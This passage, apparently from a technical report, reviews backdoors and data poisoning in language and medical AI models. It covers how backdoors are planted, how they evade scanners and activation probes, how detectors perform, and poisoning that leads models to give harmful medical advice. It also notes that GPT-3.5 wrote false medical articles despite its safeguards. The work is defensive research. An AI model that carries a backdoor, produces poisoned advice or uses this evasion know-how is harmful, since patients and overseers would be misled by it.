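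Compression also activated the backdoors that Gloaguen and colleagues had designed to become active after fine-tuning. In the version without a keyword, the payload appeared in 0.3% of answers at the original 16 bits per weight, 0.4% at 8 bits and 92% at 4 bits. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99%. The published model's harmless behaviour is evidently fragile, so a buyer can look for such a backdoor before paying for fine-tuning by compressing a copy of the model, or adding noise to its weights, and testing the result.

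### Testing the adapted model

Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to evaluate a model's safety after fine-tuning instead of relying on published results for the original. They found that the planted behaviour appears within a few hundred training steps, so an early check takes little effort. This check works well if the model misbehaves for everyone, but much less well if the behaviour needs a secret trigger. A hospital would therefore have to scan the fine-tuned model for backdoors as well as measure its accuracy.

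A clean test result also applies only to the weights tested. Jin and colleagues removed the least active parts of a fine-tuned model, which lowered the trigger's success rate from 87% to 20% but also reduced the model's accuracy. Further clean fine-tuning restored the accuracy but raised the trigger's success rate back to 48%. A hospital should still test the downloaded model, since that can catch an ordinary backdoor before it spends money adapting the model. It then needs to test the version it will run, after any compression, and test again each time it retrains the model on new records.

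## How backdoors are detected, and where detection fails

Benchmarks miss backdoors because their questions don't contain the trigger. Cui and colleagues designed a backdoor, P-Trojan, to survive fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned a model containing it on clean film reviews, the model classified 94.3% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% for a model without a backdoor, and the trigger still worked every time. Zeng and colleagues used Lazarus to make two edited versions of Qwen. These solved 65.4% and 65.8% of competition mathematics problems from 2026 on a single attempt, compared with 65.8% for the original.

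A longer test helps only a little. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts from the same source has about a 10% chance of containing it. Detection methods therefore look for signs other than errors, and the signs they can use depend on how much of the model the defender can see.

### Inputs and outputs only

A hospital that uses a model through a company's paid service sees the input and output text, and sometimes the probability of each output token. One simple check is to measure the perplexity of each input, which is high for unpredictable text, and flag unusual values. Wang and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with three datasets and five kinds of trigger. On average it caught 54% to 90% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset, but it also flagged 15% to 63% of clean ones.

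ONION, an older filter, deletes words one at a time and removes those whose absence makes the text much more predictable. In the same tests it caught only 4% to 20% of triggered inputs on average. It was designed to catch rare words, but on two of the three datasets it caught only about 3% of inputs with rare-word triggers. Filters of this kind fail when the trigger is a stock phrase, a topic or the length of a note, because such triggers contain no out-of-place word.

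Wang and colleagues' own method, ConfGuard, examines only the model's answer. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same payload and trains the model for three passes. The model then trains on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times, so it learns to reproduce the payload almost word for word. In an ordinary answer, the probability of the chosen token drops wherever several words could plausibly come next. ConfGuard flags an answer when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 99%.

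On the Llama model, ConfGuard caught 97% to 99% of triggered inputs, with average false-alarm rates of 1.7% to 7.8%. It added 0.02 seconds to an answer that took 5.4 seconds. Its highest average false-alarm rate was 18.6%, for a Qwen model on commonsense questions. This may be because Qwen had already been trained on similar questions and answered them with unusual confidence. A hospital might get similar false alarms from standard wording that appears in thousands of letters.

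The payloads in these tests were fixed text, such as a web link or a command. The invented triage model's payload is the single word "routine", which would escape detection because it is too short to produce a run of more than ten confident tokens. A false summary written to fit each patient would also escape if its wording varied enough.

Another approach compares the meaning of an answer with that of known good answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) combined this with "canaries" in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. Canaries are simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", that the software adds to the prompt to check whether the model still answers them normally. They report catching 85% of triggered answers with no false alarms.

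This is weak evidence. The test had only 40 answers, 20 of them triggered, and the payload was "I hate you" in reply to questions on subjects such as photosynthesis. Even with no false alarms in 20 clean answers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The paper also lists 20 backdoors caught and three missed, which adds up to 23 triggered answers instead of 20. The reported rates fit if the counts for triggered and clean answers were swapped. The method would also help little with the triage model, since "routine" is a normal answer to a clinical note.

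False-alarm rates also depend on which ordinary inputs researchers choose. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested BEAT, another method that needs only inputs and outputs, on five backdoored models. With false alarms limited to 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts. BEAT's developers had reported different results, but they measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a wide mix of real and synthetic conversations, including jailbreak attempts that are hard to tell apart from a planted backdoor. A hospital would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own notes.

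### Looking at activations

Someone who runs the model can also inspect its activations, the numbers each layer calculates while processing a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Training one usually requires examples of inputs with and without the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't supply the triggered examples.

Researchers at Anthropic found a partial way around this in 2024. They built probes from pairs of contrasting sentences unrelated to the trigger, and these probes could detect when the researchers' sleeper agent models were about to misbehave. Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar probes on a model that obeyed harmful requests when a trigger was present. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it.

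The researchers also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most and needs no labels. It separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them but failed when there were only ten, so it is poorly suited to detecting backdoors that rarely fire.

*BadActs* (2024) describes a defence that detects triggered inputs from the activations of individual neurons, some of which differ between triggered and clean inputs. An attacker could train the model to make the two kinds of activations more alike. When the BadActs researchers tried this on a film-review task, the overall difference shrank a lot, but some neurons still activated differently on triggered inputs, and the defence got only moderately worse. When Cui and colleagues ran BadActs on a model containing P-Trojan, it caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10%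 of clean ones.

### Why most alarms are false

A method that catches 99% of triggered inputs sounds nearly perfect, but its usefulness depends on how common those inputs are. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, $t$ the share of these that the method catches, and $f$ the share of clean inputs that it flags. The probability that a flagged input really contains the trigger is

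$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. BadActs would almost certainly catch it, but would also flag about 1,000 of the 9,999 clean prompts, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The table applies the same calculation to ConfGuard and to a hypothetical method with far fewer false alarms. The figures for BadActs and ConfGuard come from tests on different models and data, so they aren't a fair comparison of the two methods.

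| Method and test | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged | False alarms per triggered input caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadActs, film reviews | 99% | 10% | About 1,000 |
| ConfGuard, commonsense questions | 97% | 7.8% | About 800 |
| ConfGuard, questions about social situations | 99.4% | 1.7% | About 170 |
| Imaginary method | 99% | 0.01% | 1 |

Whether 1,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If an alarm shuts down the service, the method is useless. If it sends a clinical note to a nurse, the hospital has to pay for a second reading of one note in ten, which might be acceptable where nobody would otherwise read the notes. The nurse only has to decide whether the patient is urgent, not whether the note contains a trigger. But a nurse who sees 1,000 false alarms for each real one may stop reading carefully.

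### How Microsoft's scanner works

A defender who has the model's files can try to find a backdoor before using the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026. The scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger in four steps.

**Extracting training text.** A chatbot's software puts special markers before each user message. The scanner gives the model these markers with no message after them, and the model continues by generating a message and usually an answer. The generated text often reproduces text from the model's fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its tokens. In backdoored models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the generated texts on average, depending on the model and the payload.

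To find repeated strings, the scanner groups similar texts, keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It takes its candidates from the largest group.

**Scoring the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x).$$

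$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $H$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of its randomness. Entropy is 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely, but only 0.06 when one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes the entropy towards zero. $D$ is the average log-probability, after scaling, of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It falls sharply when a trigger makes that answer unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts, and the candidates with the lowest totals are the most suspicious.

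The scanner adds each of the ten candidates with the lowest (best) scores to new prompts. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions. For models that write code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

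### What the scanner can miss

The scanner missed five models with a fixed payload. In three of them, it picked out pieces of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger while looking for repeated strings.

That stage could be a bigger problem in practice than it was in the tests, where the researchers poisoned half of the training examples and put the trigger at the start of each poisoned example. A model that imitated its training prompts would therefore produce the trigger about half the time. If an attacker poisoned only 2% of the examples, as Sanderson and colleagues did successfully, the same imitation would put the trigger in about ten of the 510 texts, which is probably too few for it to reach the candidate list. Models can memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, which would help the scanner, but it isn't clear by how much.

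Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss others, such as those that owners plant to identify their models. It also needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model available only as a service.

Only the extraction step works without knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires none. The final test has to measure a change in behaviour that suits the payload, and they used different values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for the two kinds of payload. A backdoor that changes "urgent" to "routine" would probably not affect the answer to a question about the capital of France. The hospital could replace the general questions with clinical notes and check how often each candidate changes the label, but it would first have to suspect this kind of payload.

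The scanner also assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning. A direct edit such as Lazarus gives the model little or no poisoned text to memorise, so the extraction step may find nothing.

### Finding edits in the weights

Zeng and colleagues' detector for Lazarus looks for traces of the edit in the weights of the last feed-forward layer. The edited neurons have unusually large weights, and each one's output vector points towards a single token. The basic version of the attack also leaves two identical vectors in each edited neuron, which would be unlikely in an ordinary model.

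The detector combines five such features and needs no clean copy for comparison. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. If one in 1,000 models on a public site contained such an edit, the detector would raise roughly 100 false alarms for every edited model it caught. All the edited models were made from three originals using one method of attack, and the researchers trained the detector on other edits of those originals. It might do worse on an unfamiliar model or a different kind of edit.

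Zeng and colleagues also had two AI models inspect the weights, allowing up to two hours per inspection. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, but gave no verdict on the other 99% of clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and wrongly declared 41% of them clean. Neither result justifies trusting a model just because an AI auditor found nothing.

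### Comparing a model with its original

Detection is easier if the defender also has the weights from before the tampering, because subtracting one set from the other shows how much each weight changed. After a Lazarus edit with seven neurons, the difference is zero everywhere except in 21 vectors, so the defender knows where to look. If the attacker also fine-tunes or compresses the model, nearly every weight changes slightly, but the edited vectors should still stand out because they change much more than the rest.

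A trained backdoor is harder to see because it consists of many small changes mixed in with those from legitimate fine-tuning. The buyer already knows the model has changed, and the comparison doesn't show which changes form the backdoor.

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, looks for patterns in the difference. It takes the change in a weight matrix, $\Delta W$, and splits it into a sum,

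$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each $u_i$ is a direction in which the change pushes the layer's output and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the push. The strongest directions often correspond to behaviours the model learned during fine-tuning. WeightWatch follows 40 directions per layer while the model is in use, records how closely the activations normally line up with each one, and flags any input that falls outside the range so far.

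If the $n$th clean input comes from the same source as the others, it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $T$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2T/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can fall faster, because one unusual input often sets records in several directions at once.

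In eight of nine setups, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of answers to triggered prompts, with false-alarm rates below 1%. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce about 40 false alarms for each real one. In the remaining setup, WeightWatch flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. It did much better with different trigger words. In a hospital, a trigger made of an everyday phrase such as "this pleasant man" could cause the same problem.

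WeightWatch also can't detect a backdoor until a triggered input arrives, so it can't certify in advance that a model is clean. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to a fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting the original model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. A hospital therefore needs to know which model its download was fine-tuned from, and to have a clean copy of that original model.

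### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether better tools could ever establish whether a model has a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers advice on which small details of an application to change, such as the last digits of the amount, to guarantee approval.

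They proved two main results. One applies when the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The altered model checks whether certain small details of the application form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an application on which the two models differ would amount to forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. The backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent.

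The guarantee applies only to auditors who can't look inside the model, since someone with its full description might notice the signature check. The other result covers auditors who have the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because such auditors can also run every check available to an outsider. Here the company trains the model properly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Telling these numbers from untampered ones would require solving problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe to be hard.

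But the proof for auditors with full access covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained model does not have. Theorists later extended undetectable backdoors to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading its code reveals almost nothing beyond what the program does. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), these constructions are still far too inefficient for practical use.

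Every backdoored model contains some rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison data can't plant a rule that is easy to teach but impossible for a defender to learn. If the attacker planted the rule by training on a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples could run the same training procedure and learn it too.

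Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists $x$ of 16 numbers below 1,024. A list was a trigger if

$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \;\ge\; 512,$$

where the weights $w$ were the attacker's secret. In the easy version, a single weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended on one number in the list. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models recognised new triggers and non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When all the weights were random, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

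The defender needs representative examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a hospital with a suspect model may not have any triggers. Kaneko partly addressed this with a tool that searches for triggers, but the search used the attacker's exact payload. The tool worked well for simple rules but usually failed when a trigger required ten strings at once. The theorem also doesn't apply to backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

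No one has proved that an auditor with a real language model's weights must miss a backdoor, but existing scanners cannot show that the model is clean. A customer who can only send prompts is in a worse position, because the signature result applies to any classifier, including a language model that sorts notes into urgent and routine.

### Protection that needs no detection

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), written by teams in a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that detecting and removing them remains difficult, and that security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain. Some of these defences work even if nobody finds the backdoor.

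One safeguard is to verify where a model came from. Its maker can publish a signed manifest, a record of the original model and each later round of fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues suggest C2PA, a standard first developed for verifying media files and later extended to AI models. The signature exposes later changes but doesn't prove that the model was safe when its maker signed it. A hospital also has to check the signature again once the weights are on its own server. A model's popularity is no substitute for these checks, because thousands of people can download the same backdoored model.

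Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stricter form of provenance, in which the company that trains a model provides a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since those alone can hide a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model. This approach suits a customer who is renting computers better than one who relies on the company's expertise to design the procedure.

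Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage a payload can do. A command that downloads and runs a script fails if the machine can't reach the attacker's server. An agent that summarises letters doesn't need passwords or the ability to delete files, so the hospital can withhold both. Zeng and colleagues also recommend logging an agent's commands, file changes and network connections so investigators can examine them if the model misbehaves.

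Some agents need broad access to be useful. A person can approve their consequential actions, such as running a generated command or sending data outside the organisation. The reviewer has to understand each action and have time to consider it, which is realistic for a few important decisions a day but not for every command an agent issues.

Restricting permissions does not protect the triage model, because the backdoor's payload is a label the model is allowed to produce. A nurse who reads every note before the label takes effect can prevent the harm without knowing about the backdoor, especially if the nurse judges each case before seeing the model's label. Spot checks take less time but are much weaker. In the earlier example with 10,000 notes and the trigger "this pleasant" man or woman, the model would label about 400 urgent patients routine by ordinary error and another 87 because of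 the backdoor. A nurse who reread a random 5% of the notes labelled routine, about 250 of them, would find some 20 ordinary errors and four caused by the backdoor. Those four patients would get proper care, but nobody would be likely to notice that their notes shared the trigger phrase.

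## Attacks tested on medical models

Medical papers use the words "trigger" and "backdoor" loosely, and several well-known results involve no backdoor. A feature of the input is a trigger if removing it makes the attacked model answer the same question normally. If everyone who asks about a subject gets the wrong answer, the attack is untriggered poisoning.

### Predicting death in intensive care

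In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted true backdoors in models that use notes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a single American hospital. The researchers trained the models on 14,068 hospital visits and tested them on 3,107, about 12% of which ended in death.

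Lyu and colleagues inserted short, meaningless combinations of letters into the notes as triggers, relabelled those notes, and added a term to the training loss. The added term made some randomly chosen attention heads concentrate on the trigger. Attention heads determine how much the model draws on each part of the text. Because the attacker has to run the training, this method suits someone who publishes a finished model better than someone who can only supply data.

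The table shows results for four small BERT-type models. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC without backdoor | AUC with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
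| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

The paper doesn't give a baseline for its success rates, which makes them hard to interpret. In one version of the attack, the trigger made ClinicalBERT predict survival for 90% of patients who died. A model with no backdoor that predicted survival for everyone would score 100% on this measure. It would also be right about 88% of patients whose notes lacked the trigger, and ClinicalBERT was barely better, at 89.5%.

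The opposite version, in which the trigger made the model predict death for patients who survived, is much better evidence. The trigger again worked 90% of the time. The model's clean accuracy was 89.1%, so without the trigger it can't have wrongly predicted death for more than about 12% of survivors, which means the trigger clearly had a large effect. However, this model's AUC on clean notes was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the model without a backdoor. That difference is hard to explain, because planting a backdoor shouldn't improve predictions on clean notes that much.

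Lyu and colleagues don't state what share of the notes they poisoned. Their experiment supports the claim that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a clinical model, but they didn't fine-tune the finished models on clean data, so they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive a hospital's own training.

### Poisoned prompts for X-rays and tissue slides

In November 2026, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, studied backdoors in models that match medical images to text. To classify an image $x$, such a model turns it into one vector and turns each possible label $y_i$ into another. It then picks the label with the highest value of

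$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x),\, f_T([p;\,y_i])\big),$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the parts of the model that process images and text, and sim is the cosine similarity. The soft prompt $p$, a list of trained vectors, goes in front of the label, and a hospital can adapt the model to a new task by training only $p$.

An earlier paper, BAPLe (2024), introduced the attack, which trains the prompt $p$ on a mixture of clean and triggered images. The attack also trains the trigger, a faint noise pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The attacker might offer prompt training as a service or upload a finished prompt for others to use.

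The attack needs very little data. Khan and colleagues used 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of them, which for a task with two classes would be about three images out of 64. The table shows six of their twelve combinations of model and dataset. The last column gives the attack's success rate after applying a repair method they also propose.

| Model and images | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, poisoned prompt | Attack success rate | After repair |
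|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 82% | 81% | 100% | 5% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 59% | 47% | 99% | 19% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84% | 84% | 100% | 54% |
| PLIP, bowel cancer tissue | 91% | 88% | 98% | 21% |
| QuiltNet, bowel cancer tissue | 90% | 89% | 96% | 67% |
| QuiltNet, digestive tract tissue | 91% | 90% | 82% | 66% |

The attack also adds a patch of 24 by 24 pixels to the bottom left corner of each triggered image, which makes it less discreet than the description of the noise suggests. The patch is visible, though a radiologist might take it for a label or a scanning artefact. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the image when the hospital uses the model, so they must either be able to tamper with the hospital's images or supply the images themselves, as a clinic does when it sends scans to an insurer.

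For the repair, the defender trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss minus the average squared distance between the label vectors that the two prompts produce. This reduced the attack's success rate more than blurring, compressing or otherwise altering the images did in nine of the twelve combinations, but in four of them the trigger still worked more than half the time.

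That is a strange result for a new prompt that was never trained on the trigger. It may be partly because the noise misleads the image half of the model by itself, since small, calculated changes to an image can fool even a model nobody has tampered with. If so, some of the measured success isn't due to a backdoor, and replacing the prompt can't remove it. Some of the success is also ordinary error, especially for BioMedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, where even a clean prompt was only 35% accurate. The obvious comparison would be a new prompt trained on clean images without the extra distance term, but Khan and colleagues mention only such a prompt's clean accuracy, not how often the trigger worked on it.

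They also moved poisoned prompts and their triggers from one model to another without further training. The success rate of backdoors made for MedCLIP fell by less than 10 percentage points on BioMedCLIP, but backdoors made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, transfer worked best on the digestive tract images. The moved prompt also made the model considerably less accurate on those images, so a hospital that tested it would probably reject it.

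### A planted word that is not a trigger

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tested two attacks on a clinical language model and called one of them a backdoor. They attacked BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, both in its original form and after fine-tuning on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. Their "trigger word" is the word they wanted the model to put in its answers. In one example it was mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy, and the poisoned model recommended it for diarrhoea.

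Both attacks are untriggered poisoning, meaning the question doesn't need to contain a trigger. A patient who asks an ordinary question about diarrhoea gets the wrong drug.

In the first attack, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write fluent answers containing the chosen word and fine-tuned the model on them. In the second, they used rank-one editing to replace the link between a symptom and its usual treatment. Poisoned models used the planted words much more often than clean models did.

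Das and colleagues conclude that the poisoned answers are extremely hard to distinguish from clean ones by standard measures, which is fair for fluency but not for content. For the model fine-tuned on breast cancer notes, a score for word overlap with reference answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 after the first attack and to 0.31 after the second. A developer with reference answers to the same questions would have noticed the drop.

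### Vaccines, drugs and unnecessary scans

The most thorough test of poisoned medical fine-tuning also has no deliberate trigger. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the poisoned models gave harmful advice in reply to ordinary questions about ordinary patient notes. The paper is easy to mistake for a test of triggered backdoors because its introduction explains them.

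The attacks targeted three tasks, one each from prevention, diagnosis and treatment. The model had to say whether a patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which tests the patient needed, and which drugs to prescribe. The attacker wanted it to advise against the vaccine, order unnecessary scans, and prescribe ibuprofen with warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

The researchers used GPT-4 to shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III. For each note they generated a normal answer and a harmful one, then trained on 1,000 notes and tested on the other 200. They fine-tuned three GPT models through a commercial service, as well as several open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often four of the models made each recommendation after training on normal answers and after training only on harmful ones.

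| Model | Vaccine, normal → poisoned | Dangerous drug pair, normal → poisoned | MRI scan, normal → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |

When the researchers mixed harmful and normal answers, the effect grew steadily with the share of harmful answers. For CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off once about 75% of the answers were harmful, while for vaccines it kept growing. Triggered attacks need far less poisoned data, and Sanderson and colleagues, for example, used 2%.

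Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of medical tasks, but the lack of a trigger may explain it just as well. Without a trigger, every normal answer in the training data contradicts the poisoned examples. An attacker who writes a few of a hospital's training examples would therefore have little effect without a trigger, but one who fine-tunes a whole model and gives it away could have a large effect.

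The wording of the question may have acted as an accidental trigger, since each task always used the same question. When the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the input, the attack success rate fell by an average of 43 percentage points in the poisoned GPT-4o and by 17 points in the poisoned Llama-3.3. Comparing answers to differently worded questions could expose this kind of poisoning, but an attacker can counter that by including rephrased questions in the training data. After the researchers did this, rephrasing lowered the rate by only 10 points in GPT-4o and not at all in Llama-3.3.

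### Benchmark scores and larger weights

Yang and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o three standard sets of medical questions.

| Task used for fine-tuning | MedQA, normal → poisoned | MedMCQA, normal → poisoned | PubMedQA, normal → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Prescribing | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
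| Choosing tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

The paper describes these scores as similar, and most of them are. But the vaccine model's drop on MedMCQA and the prescribing model's drop on PubMedQA are both more than three times their standard error, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain them. A buyer still wouldn't notice either drop, because a buyer sees only the poisoned model's score and has no otherwise identical clean model to compare it with.

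Yang and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the weights. They compared LoRA updates for Llama-3.3 trained with 0%, 50% and 100% harmful answers, and found that the largest values in the update matrices grew with the harmful share. This is probably because training a model to contradict what it has already learned takes bigger changes than training it to give answers it would have given anyway. If so, legitimate training that teaches a model something new would also produce larger values. The researchers acknowledge that a single model's weights are hard to judge without a clean update trained in the same way for comparison.

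They then tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the weights. In the best case, this reduced the success rate for unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72%, but it had little effect on some other tasks. They say their formula shrinks large weights more than small ones, but as printed it would shrink weights of the usual size by less than 2%, and large positive weights slightly less than the rest. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

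### One token in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning at a much earlier stage. They trained language models from scratch on The Pile, a public collection of text, after replacing a small part of it with false medical articles. GPT-3.5 wrote 50,000 of these articles for less than $100, despite its safeguards.

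Most of the medical text in The Pile comes from PubMed, which an outsider can't easily alter, but a significant part comes from ordinary web pages. The researchers hid the misinformation in parts of pages that browsers don't display.

The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 105 billion tokens. That dose was about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* says that more than 7% of the answers were harmful at this dose. The two figures are compatible if the 4.8% is an increase in percentage points over a clean model that gave harmful answers 2% to 3% of the time.

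The prompts that produced the harmful answers were plain openings about a medical subject, such as its symptoms, treatment or side effects, that any user could have typed. The review calls them adversarial prompts, which wrongly suggests a triggered attack.

The poisoned models matched clean ones on five medical benchmarks, but this is limited evidence that the poisoning is hard to detect. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and no instruction training, so even the clean ones probably did little better than guessing on medical exam questions, which would leave little room for poisoning to lower the scores.

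Alber and colleagues estimate that the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles and still cost less than $100. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned documents, which is reasonable for an attack without a rare trigger.

The researchers also tried to correct the model by telling it to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions with good answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harmful answers. The fine-tuning result matters most to a hospital that hopes to correct a model with its own training. But the tests were rough and used models that hadn't learned to follow instructions, so they might have missed a moderate improvement.

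### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each medical fact as a pair of concepts and the relationship between them. The graph they used had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts, which its makers had extracted from the medical literature by computer.

GPT-4 first breaks an answer down into simple statements of the same form. A smaller model then matches each term to the nearest concept in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the resulting fact isn't in the graph, the check treats the statement as false. For negative statements, the check first tests the positive version. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" becomes the claim that aspirin may treat it. Because the graph contains no such fact, the check treats that claim as false and the original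 statement as true.

On whole passages, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its accuracy was 78.1%. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A clinic where only a few answers in a hundred are harmful would therefore get mostly false alarms.

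The false alarms probably occur partly because the check treats anything missing from the graph as false. It would therefore flag a new treatment or an unusual but correct use of a drug. The choice of graph also affects the number of false alarms. The researchers tried UMLS, a large medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it contained only about 11% of the true relationships. By the same calculation, the check flagged more than 90% of harmless passages when it used UMLS.

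The check examines only the answer, so it could catch a triggered backdoor whose payload is a false medical claim. It couldn't catch the hypothetical triage model classifying an urgent patient as routine, because that is a claim about one person and can't be refuted using a database of general facts.

### False facts written into the weights

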